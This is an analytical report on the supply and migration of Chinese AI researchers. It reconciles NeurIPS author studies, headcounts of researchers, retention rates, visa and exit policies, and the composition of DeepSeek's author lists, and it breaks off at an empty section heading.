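MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) describes that first attempt, which covered the 2018 conference. Of the 3,824 authors at the conference, 1,087 had Chinese surnames. The researchers looked up the backgrounds of 69 of these, drawn at random, and estimated that 955 authors, a quarter of the total, were Chinese-born. They usually judged this by where an author had taken a first degree. The margin of error was 7.8 per cent of the surname group, or about two percentage points of the whole conference.

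They also checked all 113 people whose papers NeurIPS had chosen for oral presentation, a far more selective group. Only ten were Chinese-born, and all of them worked at an American institution or were about to join one. China's share of this group was therefore much smaller than its share of the conference. The field has changed too much since 2018 for that result to describe the present, but repeating the check on recent oral presentations would be more useful than taking another large sample of ordinary papers.

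MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* estimates that the number of Chinese-educated authors grew from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 a decade later.

The first full edition covered 675 authors from the 2019 conference. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reported that American institutions employed nearly 60 per cent of them and Chinese institutions 10.6 per cent. China was already the largest source of first degrees, at 29 per cent. About 20 per cent had taken theirs in the United States, according to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, a summary of the study for AI practitioners.

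The second edition found that China's share of first degrees had risen to 47 per cent in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment's later edition implies a figure of 46 per cent for the same year. The difference is negligible, but it suggests that Carnegie recalculated the earlier results instead of copying them.

| Conference | Study | Authors sampled | First degree: China | First degree: US | Work: China | Work: US |
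|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 29% | about 20% | 11% | nearly 60% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo, with Carnegie's workplace figures | Smaller than in 2025 | 46–47% | Above 13% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | The Economist | Almost 4,000 | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025 | Carnegie | More than 10,000 | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

The 2019 figure of 29 per cent is based on a sample of 675 authors, so its margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. The share has since risen by at least 22 points, which is too much for sampling error to explain. The workplace columns are less comparable over time, because the 2019 figures go by the employer's headquarters, whereas Carnegie says its own go by where people work.

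MacroPolo called its sample the top 20 per cent of AI researchers, presumably because NeurIPS accepted 21.6 per cent of submitted papers in 2019. But an acceptance rate is a share of submissions, not of researchers. MacroPolo gives an only slightly higher rate for 2022, 25.6 per cent, although the number of accepted papers had nearly doubled since 2019. A conference can accept the same proportion of papers while including a much larger share of the field's researchers.

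If Carnegie's percentages hold for all 25,677 NeurIPS authors in 2025, about 14,600 had a first degree from China, 15 times the estimate for 2018. Most of that increase came from the growth of the conference, which grew by a factor of 6.7 over those seven years, while China's share grew by a factor of 2.3. The number of authors with American first degrees also rose more than fourfold, from under 800 to about 3,300, even though their share fell. This assumes that their share in 2018 was close to the 20 per cent found a year later.

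### Two studies of the 2025 conference

The Economist traced almost 4,000 authors from 600 papers. Carnegie sampled more than 10,000 authors, about 40 per cent of the total, and used AI tools to handle the larger number.

Many readers learned of The Economist's study from newspapers that described it loosely. The study recorded the first degrees of authors, most of whom don't present anything, but City AM wrote of "presenting researchers" who began their careers in China. City AM's figure for 2019, 29 per cent, is the same as MacroPolo's, so The Economist probably took its starting point from MacroPolo. If so, the widely quoted rise from 29 to about 50 per cent compares samples from two different teams.

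In both studies, China leads the United States on both measures. Authors with Chinese first degrees outnumber those with American ones by more than four to one, but authors working in China outnumber those working in the United States by only about 1.2 to one.

### Why one study found 51 per cent and the other 57

A random sample rarely matches the whole group exactly. For a simple random sample, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

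margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n the number of people sampled. With p = 0.51 and n = 4,000, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points either way.

That is too small for The Economist's study, because its authors came in groups. People who write a paper together often studied in the same country. If seven authors of one paper all went to Chinese universities, they tell an analyst much less than seven strangers would. The correction is to replace n with a smaller, effective number:

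effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of authors per paper, about 6.6 in this sample, and r measures how alike co-authors are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). The Economist's value of r is unknown. If r is 0.5, the 4,000 authors give about the same precision as 1,050 independent ones, and the margin of error doubles to 3 points. If r is 1, they give the same precision as 600 independent authors, one per paper, and the margin is 4 points.

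Carnegie's margin of error is below one point if it sampled authors individually. The combined margin for the difference between the studies is then about 3 points when r is 0.5, and about 4 in the extreme case. If Carnegie sampled whole papers, as the other study did, the combined margin is still under 5 points in the extreme case. Chance could easily account for two or three points of the six-point difference, but very probably not for all six.

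The rest must come from differences of method, and there are several candidates.

**Sampling papers or people.** At 6.6 authors each, the 5,823 accepted papers would list about 38,000 names, covering 25,677 people, or about one and a half papers per person. In a sample of 600 papers, someone with five papers is about four times as likely to appear as someone with one. If Carnegie gave each person an equal chance of selection, its results give less weight to prolific authors. This would help explain the gap only if prolific authors are less likely than others to have studied in China.

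AI tools can search thousands of CVs, but they can confuse people with the same name. This is a particular problem for Chinese names in Latin letters, since different Chinese names often have the same spelling. Such an error would often replace one Chinese-educated researcher with another, leaving the country totals unchanged.

A study that counts Hong Kong with mainland China will report a higher Chinese share than one that lists it separately. If a study assigns researchers to the country where their employer is headquartered, those at American companies' Beijing laboratories count as working in the United States rather than China, but the figures for first degrees don't change.

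Some authors, especially new doctoral students, have no public CV. An analyst can leave them in the total as "unknown" or remove them. If 510 authors in a sample of 1,000 have a known first degree from China and 100 have no traceable degree, China's share is 51 per cent of all authors but 57 per cent of those with a known degree.

The last explanation fits the published numbers well. All four of Carnegie's shares are higher than The Economist's, and dividing The Economist's shares by 0.9 gives almost the same figures as Carnegie's.

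| | The Economist | The Economist ÷ 0.9 | Carnegie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 51% | 57% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Working in China | 37% | 41% | 41% |
| Working in the US | 32% | 36% | 34% |

The pattern would make sense if Carnegie dropped anyone with an incomplete record and The Economist did not. Papers usually list their authors' workplaces, so unknown workplaces should be rarer than unknown degrees. But there is no direct evidence that the two studies handled missing data differently, and four rounded numbers can fit the pattern by chance.

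The disagreement is unimportant for most purposes. The ratio of Chinese to American first degrees is 4.3 in one study and 4.4 in the other, and a problem with the total used to calculate both countries' shares would not change that ratio. It is fair to say that China's share is between half and three-fifths.

### Digital Science's wider count

The claim that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined is based on Digital Science's count of people who publish on AI. Daniel Hook, the company's chief executive, analysed papers from 2000 to 2024 to produce the 2025 figure of 30,000 researchers for China.

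Readers can easily confuse this claim with a similar one about papers. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) is about publications. Despite its headline, it reports only that China's output in 2024 "matched" that of the other three combined. Equal output wouldn't by itself mean equal numbers of researchers, since people publish at different rates.

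Counting researchers from a database of papers requires working out which papers belong to the same person. The total will be too low if two researchers called Wei Zhang are treated as one, and too high if one Wei Zhang who changed university is counted twice. Merging different people is probably the more common error for Chinese names, but stricter rules to prevent it will split more individuals into two. The total also depends on the definition of an "active" researcher, because a rule requiring one paper in five years would include many people whom a rule requiring three papers in two years would leave out.

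The NeurIPS studies provide a rough check on Digital Science's counts of active AI researchers. Based on Carnegie's shares, about 10,500 of the 2025 NeurIPS authors worked in China and 8,700 in the United States. Digital Science's later figures, from November 2026, are 51,000 active researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. If both sets of figures are right, one conference would account for about a fifth of China's active AI researchers but more than three-fifths of America's.

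Three-fifths is a high share for a single conference that many AI researchers skip in any one year, even if researchers in the United States concentrate on the top conferences while many in China publish elsewhere. Digital Science may therefore be missing a good number of Americans, perhaps because it defines AI research or activity narrowly. The direction of the lead should carry more weight than the four-to-one ratio of headcounts (more exactly, 3.6).

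Students account for part of the difference. They make up 47 per cent of China's current cohort in Digital Science's data, against about 30 per cent in the West. Excluding students at those rates leaves roughly 27,000 researchers in China and 9,800 in the United States, and lowers the ratio to 2.8. Doctoral students do much of the work behind published AI papers, but not all of them will stay in research, so whether to exclude them depends on the question being asked.

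### Why Stanford ranks the United States first

In April 2026 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published a summary of its yearly survey of the field that appeared to contradict all this. *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the United States first "by far" in the number of AI researchers and developers.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its country totals from Zeki, a talent-data company that identifies people "outside of China" from research papers, data repositories and new AI models. The United States had the highest total in 2025, at 220,520, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. Because the ranking excludes China, it can show only that the United States leads the other countries included.

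The report states the limitation in its section on authors and inventors, but the chapter's highlights and the web page that presents them, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), omit it. Journalists then repeated the ranking. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) explained that Zeki tracks people outside China, but also quoted without comment the statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country.

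Stanford's claim could still be true under Zeki's very broad definition, which counts almost 16 times as many people in the United States as Digital Science does. Only 42 per cent of them have a doctorate, and about 13 per cent have a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. China would match the American total if a count like Zeki's found 4.3 times as many people there as Digital Science's 51,000. That seems likely if the American multiple of 16 is any guide. But Zeki's method also includes software developers and people in industry, who may make up a larger share of the American total than of the Chinese one.

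A count of published researchers can also put the United States first. TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) describes a study by an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the Chinese data company Dongbi. The study covered high-quality publications from 2015 to 2024 and showed China closing in on the United States, whereas Digital Science had China far ahead in the same year. The ten-year window may partly explain the difference, because it includes people who published in 2016, when the United States had a larger share of the field, and have since stopped. Counting only high-quality publications probably also raises the US share.

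China's lead in AI researchers working in the country is large in Digital Science's broad count of recent authors, small at NeurIPS, and absent in a count of selected publications over a longer period. Of these counts, only the NeurIPS studies record where people took their first degrees, so only they provide direct evidence of what Chinese education produces.

### Promotion rules and long author lists

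Chinese researchers have had career reasons to publish at NeurIPS. During a dispute with the conference in March 2026, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) said it would stop counting NeurIPS papers in its evaluations, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis for AI practitioners. This implies that those papers had counted before. American universities also reward conference papers, so the bias depends on how much stronger the incentive is in China, which nobody seems to have measured.

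Stronger incentives could raise the number of papers or the number of names on each. Longer author lists alone would be enough to create China's lead by workplace. If teams in China and the United States published equal numbers of papers, and the American teams listed an average of six authors on each, the Chinese teams would need to average only 7.2 to produce Carnegie's 41 to 34 per cent. Either study could remove this effect by splitting the credit for each paper among its authors, as CSRankings does.

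China's lead in first degrees is much harder to explain by longer author lists. Papers by Chinese-educated researchers would need to list more than four times as many authors as papers by American-educated ones, which is unlikely because the two groups often write papers together.

### Researchers who don't publish

The studies also miss researchers whose employers keep their work secret. Stanford HAI reports that industry produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic details of several of their largest models, such as the size of the training data. A company that withholds those details is unlikely to let its staff publish the methods used to build the models. People who move from a university to one of these companies may therefore drop out of the NeurIPS figures as their work becomes more influential.

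China's seven-point lead by workplace in Carnegie's study equals about 1,800 authors, and its five-point lead in The Economist's equals about 1,300. If American companies employ that many more unpublished researchers of NeurIPS standard than Chinese companies do, the two countries are level. The leading American laboratories are large enough to make this plausible.

About 11,300 more AI researchers took their first degrees in China than in the United States. For secrecy to account for this gap, the researchers it keeps out of the count would have to include about 11,300 more people with American first degrees than with Chinese ones. That is very unlikely, because many researchers at American companies took their first degrees in China.

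### First degree and nationality

Using the first degree as a stand-in for nationality misses Chinese citizens who went abroad at 18 and counts foreigners who studied in China as Chinese. In its 2018 count, MacroPolo tried to reduce these errors by using the location of an author's high school where that was known. It acknowledged that Chinese-born people with American first degrees still counted as American if their high school was unknown, which lowers the Chinese share. It also had to exclude some people with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because it couldn't trace their education.

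The number of people affected is probably modest. If, hypothetically, one in five authors with American first degrees had grown up in China, correcting for this would raise the Chinese share in Carnegie's study from 57 to just under 60 per cent and lower the American share from 13 to about 10.

A study of education doesn't need that correction, but a first degree doesn't show who trained someone to do research. An author with a first degree from Nanjing and a doctorate from Stanford counts fully towards China in this column, so the 57 per cent overstates what Chinese universities achieve alone.

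### The 2026 sanctions dispute

The next set of figures may be harder to interpret. On 23 March 2026 the California-based foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook tying submissions to American sanctions law, a rule that would have excluded companies such as Huawei. Two days later the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers or provide services such as reviewing, according to the timeline in Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) reported that CAST accused the organisers of politicising academic affairs.

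NeurIPS withdrew the rule on 27 March. The Reuters journalist Baptista reported that the organisers apologised and said they had issued the rule in error. Earlier restrictions had covered fewer organisations and caused no comparable protest.

The dispute continued after the reversal. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn funding for scientists who wanted to attend and some scientists had refused to help oversee reviewing. The first conference since then runs from 6 to 12 December 2026 in Sydney, with satellite events in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December, according to NeurIPS (2026).

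A partial boycott would reduce China's share by workplace more than its share of first degrees. Suppose the 2026 conference had the same mix of authors as in 2025, except that a quarter of those working in China stayed away and nobody replaced them. China's share by workplace would fall from 41 to 34 per cent and America's would rise from 34 to 38, putting the United States back in first place even though no researchers had moved. China's share of first degrees would fall only from 57 to 53 per cent, because many Chinese-educated authors work abroad. An analyst who finds such a drop in the 2026 data should check it against another machine-learning conference before concluding that China has lost researchers.

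## Measuring who stays in China, who leaves and who returns

Chinese universities add to the number of AI researchers in China only if their graduates work there. About a third of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China worked there in 2019, and more than two-thirds did in 2025. That increase accounts for about half of the rise in China's share of elite AI researchers.

### Retention rates since 2019

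A country's retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from that country who now work there, including those who left and returned. There are two sets of estimates for China.

| Conference | The Economist | Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About a third | 37% |
| 2022 | 58% | 57% |
| 2025 | 68% | 69% |

The 37 per cent comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, in which Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors. They found that another 56 per cent of the Chinese-educated authors were at American institutions. The Economist also used MacroPolo's work for 2019 and 2022, so only the 2025 rates come from separate samples.

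China still loses nearly a third of the elite researchers its universities educate. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States kept 89 per cent of theirs in 2025, South Korea 77 per cent and Europe 60 per cent.

In The Economist's 2025 sample, 22 per cent of authors with a Chinese first degree worked at American institutions, down from 56 per cent in 2019. About 10 per cent worked in countries other than China and the United States. American institutions employed 32 per cent of all authors in the sample, and about 35 per cent of these had a Chinese first degree, which is 11 per cent of all authors.

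The rise in retention is probably smaller than it looks, partly because MacroPolo's 2019 figures assigned authors to the country where their employer was headquartered. If 5 per cent of the Chinese-educated authors worked in China for American companies, the true retention rate in 2019 was 42 per cent.

The growth of the conference may also have raised the retention rate without changing anyone's plans to stay or leave. Suppose 37 of 100 Chinese-educated authors work in China. If the conference then expands and accepts another 100, of whom 90 were always going to stay, retention rises from 37 to 64 per cent (127 out of 200). Neither study separates this effect from real changes in migration.

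Graduate students count as working at their universities, regardless of where they plan to go next. A doctoral student from Wuhan who is now at Stanford therefore counts as having left China, even if she plans to return next year, and a Tsinghua student with a job waiting in California counts as retained.

### Staying for graduate school and coming back

Retention can rise because fewer people leave or because more of them return. According to The Economist, 12 per cent of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2019 and 28 per cent by 2025. About three-fifths of the Chinese-educated authors in 2025 had stayed in China for graduate study. These figures fit together as follows:

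retention rate = p × k + (1 − p) × r

- p is the share who did their graduate study in China.
- k is the share of that group who now work in China.
- r is the return rate of those who studied abroad.

For 2025, p is 0.60, r is 0.28 and the retention rate is 0.68, so k is about 0.95, meaning that nearly everyone who did graduate study in China was still there.

The Economist gives no value of p for 2019. If k was 0.95 that year too, a retention rate of one-third implies that about 26 per cent had stayed in China for graduate study. Raising p to 60 per cent, with the return rate still at 12 per cent, would have lifted retention from 33 to 62 per cent. Raising only the return rate, to 28 per cent, would have lifted retention to 45 per cent.

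On these assumptions, about three-quarters of the increase came from people who never left for graduate school, and a quarter from people who came back. News coverage focuses on returnees, probably because a famous professor moving to Beijing is more newsworthy than a student staying there.

### How much of China's gain came from retention

China's share of the world's elite AI researchers is roughly the share who earned their first degree in China (production) multiplied by the share of those graduates who work there (retention).

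| Conference | Production | Retention | Production × retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 11% |
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 26% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 39% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the product rose by 13.1 percentage points. The change in production alone would have raised it by 6.3 points, from 26.2 to 32.5 per cent, and the change in retention alone would have raised it by 5.5 points. The remaining 1.3 points arose because the additional researchers also stayed at the higher rate. If those 1.3 points are split equally, production accounts for 53 per cent of the gain and retention for 47 per cent.

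Starting from 2019 gives almost the same answer. The product rose by 28.6 points. Production alone would have added 10.4 points and retention alone 9.3. If the joint effect of 9 points is split equally between them, production accounts for 52 per cent of the gain.

The share attributed to retention depends somewhat on the source. It rises to about 56 per cent with The Economist's figures for 2019 and 2025, and falls to 43 per cent with Carnegie's figures if the true retention rate in 2019 was 42 per cent. All of these results can fairly be described as about half.

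If either change had not happened, the United States would probably still have been ahead in 2025. Each estimate below keeps one factor at its 2022 level. The estimates assume that two-thirds of the Chinese-educated researchers outside China work in the United States, as The Economist's figures suggest, and that everyone else chooses where to work as they did in 2025.

| Elite researchers in 2025 | Working in China | Working in the US |
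|---|---|---|
| As Carnegie measured | 41% | 34% |
| With retention still at 57% | 34% | 39% |
| With production still at 46% | 33% | 38% |

At 2025 production levels, the two countries would have had the same number of researchers working in them if China's retention rate had been about 62 per cent, roughly seven points lower than it was. A modest return to old migration patterns would therefore remove China's lead by workplace.

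The split is imperfect because production and retention affect each other. A new laboratory in Hangzhou may raise retention by keeping a graduate in China who would otherwise have gone to Boston. It may also raise production by drawing into research a graduate who would otherwise have become a programmer. Some of the effect attributed to production may therefore be due to China's AI industry rather than its schools and universities.

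### Researchers already in America mostly stay

Although retention in China has risen, most Chinese-educated researchers already in the United States have stayed there. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on the 87% who stayed is about seven percentage points.

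Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Most of the 41 worked for seven of the largest American technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia.

Of the ten who left for China, two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

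American government data also show that most foreign doctoral graduates of American universities stay in the United States, though the data cover all of science and engineering. The National Science Board gives stay rates for 2023, which measure the share of these graduates who still live in the country some years after graduating.

| Citizenship | After about 5 years (2017–19 graduates) | After about 10 years (2012–14 graduates) |
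|---|---|---|
| China, with Hong Kong and Macau | 83% | 85% |
| India | 86% | 75% |
| South Korea | 50% | 45% |
| All countries | 73% | 68% |

The two columns cover different graduates, so the higher Chinese rate after ten years doesn't mean that people left and came back. The older graduates finished before relations between the two countries worsened.

The share of Chinese doctoral graduates who stay in the United States has fallen from a very high level. More than 90 per cent of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*.

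Among Chinese citizens, the share of graduates planning to stay in the United States fell from 82.7 per cent of those who graduated in 2012–15 to 78.7 per cent in 2020–23. But the share with a definite job or postdoctoral position there rose from 49 to 60 per cent.

### How both can be true

The two sets of evidence mostly cover different people. The 87 per cent figure is for researchers who were already in the United States in 2019, while the Chinese retention rate for 2025 includes many people who were still at school or university in 2019.

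A rough calculation shows how much the younger authors must differ from the older ones. Of every 100 Chinese-educated authors in 2019, 37 worked in China and 56 in the United States. If a tenth of those 56 moved to China by 2025 and everyone else stayed where they were, about 43 of the original 100 would be in China. If this older group made up a fifth of the Chinese-educated authors in 2025, about 75 per cent of the younger ones would have to work in China for the overall rate to reach 69 per cent.

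America has therefore kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had, while attracting a smaller share of each new generation. Sheehan and Zhuang reach the same conclusion, though they say the data on new arrivals is limited.

The share of Chinese doctoral students who train in America can fall even as their number grows. Chinese citizens on temporary visas earned about 4,500 American science and engineering doctorates a year in 2012–15 and 5,800 a year in 2020–23, but Chinese universities expanded their own doctoral programmes much faster over that period.

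The number may have begun to fall since then. Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked in 2019 at 372,000 students, according to Simon's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026). Most people who started a doctorate after that peak won't appear in the graduation figures until the middle of this decade.

*China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports, citing Stanford HAI's AI Index, that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent fall in the latest year. These percentages imply that the number had already fallen by about 45 per cent before the latest year.

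Part of that collapse may be an artefact. Databases usually detect a move when a researcher publishes from a new address, so counts for the latest year tend to be incomplete. The figure also covers scholars from all countries, and it still shows more of them entering the United States than leaving.

### Reading the migration figures

The Carnegie Endowment reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and that China had a net loss of 1,729. These figures appear to be the number of people in the sample who work in a country minus the number who took a first degree there, rather than movements during one year. In the sample of about 10,280 researchers, 34.2 per cent work in the United States and 13 per cent took a first degree there. The difference is about 2,180, which matches the published figure within rounding.

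Someone who moved to California in 2004 therefore counts towards the gain in 2025. Relative to the number of researchers with a Chinese first degree, China's loss shrank from about 41 per cent in 2022 to about 29 per cent in 2025.

Carnegie's 30 to one ratio compares Chinese-educated researchers working in the United States with American-educated researchers working in China. It was 46 to one in 2022. The ratio does not measure how many people return to China, because it classifies researchers by where they took their first degree. A researcher from Nanjing who took a first degree in China, earned a doctorate at Stanford and went home to work is counted on neither side.

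The 30-to-one ratio also reflects the size of the two groups, since the sample contains 4.4 times as many people with Chinese first degrees as with American ones. After adjusting for that, a Chinese-educated researcher is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-educated one is to work in China.

Carnegie found that the share of US-based researchers who have a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points. However, the share of Chinese-educated researchers who choose the United States must have fallen, given how many more now work in China. Some reports get the direction of this change wrong. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), for example, states that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States rose over three years.

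### Jobs, pay and recruitment plans

China's AI industry now gives researchers a reason to stay that barely existed ten years ago. Sheehan and Zhuang note that researchers used to have few chances to do leading AI work in China, whereas Chinese companies now train frontier models. Chinese employers also recruit abroad. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou were among those looking for returnees at NeurIPS in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30 per cent of the AI researchers in the student's circle returned to China. That is close to The Economist's return rate, but one person's circle is weak evidence.

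Pay is not the main attraction for most of those who return to China. Silicon Valley pay packages are often two or three times as large as those in China, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the New York-based Asia Society told the magazine that the gap was narrowing and that many Chinese professionals also met a "bamboo ceiling" in American workplaces. Stan notes that Chinese AI and chip companies have begun giving engineers shares to keep them.

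Early-career researchers who had moved back to China told The Economist that jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the drawbacks. They complained of long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies, and some still thought America had the better research environment.

The Chinese government has been trying to bring scientists home since well before the AI boom. It launched the Thousand Talents Program in 2008 and a version for younger scientists in 2011. In its 2017 AI strategy, it promised competitive pay to attract leading researchers back, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*. A current scheme, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing.

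These plans can't explain most of the rise in retention, because they are aimed at people who have left. Even if they brought back every additional returnee since 2019, they would account for only about a quarter of the rise. And many returnees would have come back without them, because jobs in China improved over the same years.

Returnees may matter more than their number suggests. A working paper by Ru, Tang and colleagues, summarised in the Stanford brief, covers 1.2 million scientists who published in selective journals. It found that annual returns to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The quality of local scientists' work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 per cent in the year they first wrote a paper with a returnee and by about 15 per cent after three years.

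The journals cover chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so the results may not apply to AI. The gains were mostly in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences. The authors also identified Chinese scientists by their names, so an American-born chemist called Chen who took a job in Shanghai would count as a returnee.

### Visas, funding and suspicion

American policy has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come to the United States and less comfortable for them to stay. From 2018, Chinese students faced long visa delays and talk of a complete ban. The same year, the Justice Department started the China Initiative, which led to investigations of academics of Chinese descent. Many of the prosecutions collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially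 profiled them.

A presidential order of May 2020 barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States, and Carnegie partly attributes the higher retention to such restrictions. In the article that 凤凰网 summarises, Damien Ma urges the American government to revoke the order because American AI progress relies heavily on Chinese talent.

Pressure grew again in 2025. Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. The Trump administration also sought deep cuts to research budgets and raised the cost of H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, told CNN that Chinese universities saw the changes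 as "a gift from Trump".

These recent measures cannot have had much effect on the 2025 figures. Authors submitted their papers to that conference in the spring, and most had chosen where to study or work years earlier. Any effect should appear in the author lists of the late 2020s.

The timing of the earlier changes helps to separate pull factors from push factors. Retention rose by about 20 percentage points between the 2019 and 2022 conferences and by 12 points in the next three years. Researchers submitted their 2022 papers several months before ChatGPT appeared, so the global AI boom can't have caused the larger rise. The visa order took effect between those two conferences, as did the pandemic, when both countries restricted travel and flights became scarce.

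That favours push as the explanation for the first period, although Chinese technology companies and doctoral programmes were already growing. The way MacroPolo classified employers probably also exaggerates the early rise. After 2022, pull is the more convincing explanation, because retention kept rising even after China lifted its pandemic restrictions in 2023. Ma describes the shift as both a push and a pull in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

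A fair test would compare where Chinese applicants affected by the 2020 order later worked with where similar, unaffected applicants did. This may be possible because the order applied only to people with ties to certain Chinese institutions. The NeurIPS studies are not designed to make this comparison.

### Few foreigners move to China

China has been much better at keeping its own researchers than at attracting researchers from other countries. The Carnegie figures reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* imply that only about 3 per cent of elite researchers in China earned their first degree in another country, compared with about two-thirds of those in the United States.

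Even the 3 per cent probably overstates the share of foreigners, since it includes Chinese citizens who earned their first degree abroad and then returned to China.

The government's efforts to recruit more foreign scientists have met resistance at home. The New York Times' *China Wants Foreign Scientists. The Public Says No, Thanks* (2025) reported that many Chinese people objected online when the government announced a visa for young foreign science and technology graduates in 2025, at a time when Chinese graduates were struggling to find work. Universities have had more success with established scientists. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel Prize winner, but the list covers all fields, and several of the people on it have Chinese names, so they may be returnees.

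### Exit controls

The Chinese government has also restricted some researchers' travel abroad since 2026. *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (Park, 2026) reported in May that some prominent researchers, founders and executives at private companies needed official approval to go abroad. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that regulations in effect since 15 September allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that could threaten industrial or technological security.

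The analyst Li, quoted in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects that elite researchers may still find ways to cross borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. The Chinese restrictions could have the opposite effect, since they seem to affect the most prominent people most. They might also deter some researchers abroad from returning, if they may not be able to leave again.

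The controls came too late to affect the 2025 conference, but they will complicate later comparisons because China's retention rate includes both researchers who stay for better jobs and those who stay because the police hold their passports.

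## Checking the figures against the teams that build AI models

NeurIPS authors may not resemble the people who build leading AI models, since many are students and some companies keep their best researchers' work secret. The technical papers that companies release with their models often name everyone who contributed, so they can be used to check the figures. The most detailed studies of these papers cover DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou whose R1 model rivalled the best American ones in January 2025. They found that just over half of the authors named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. The true share is probably higher, because the career records used in the studies contain errors.

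### The Hoover studies of DeepSeek

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, began with five papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and January 2025. They looked up all 223 authors in the publication database OpenAlex and found 211. OpenAlex records the institutions people list on their papers, so they could put these in date order to trace careers, such as a move from China to the United States and back. Ten of the 211 had no recorded institution, which left 201.

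In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published an update by the same researchers that added DeepSeek's papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4. In both studies, the core team is the 31 people named on every paper.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
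| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Core team members only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of the 28 with data | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Average citations, authors with an American affiliation | About 2,200 | 4,108 |

The 53.5 per cent figure leaves out 85 authors with no known affiliation. The share would be 65 per cent if all of them had spent their careers in China, and 41 per cent if none had.

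Authors with an American affiliation were the most cited group in both studies. In the 2025 study, 31 of these 49 authors had the affiliation for only one year. Nine had it for five years or more, and only three of those nine were still in the United States. In the update, 70 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China.

DeepSeek's author lists include many people who aren't researchers. Of the 197 authors on the paper for V3, the model R1 was based on, 30 worked in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance. Together they make up almost a quarter of the list.

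Zegart and Johnston also used citation counts to challenge the idea that DeepSeek relied on inexperienced staff. DeepSeek's core team had a median of 501 citations in 2025, compared with 338 for the authors listed for OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's most regular contributors with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249, lower than OpenAI's.

### Counting degrees instead of affiliations

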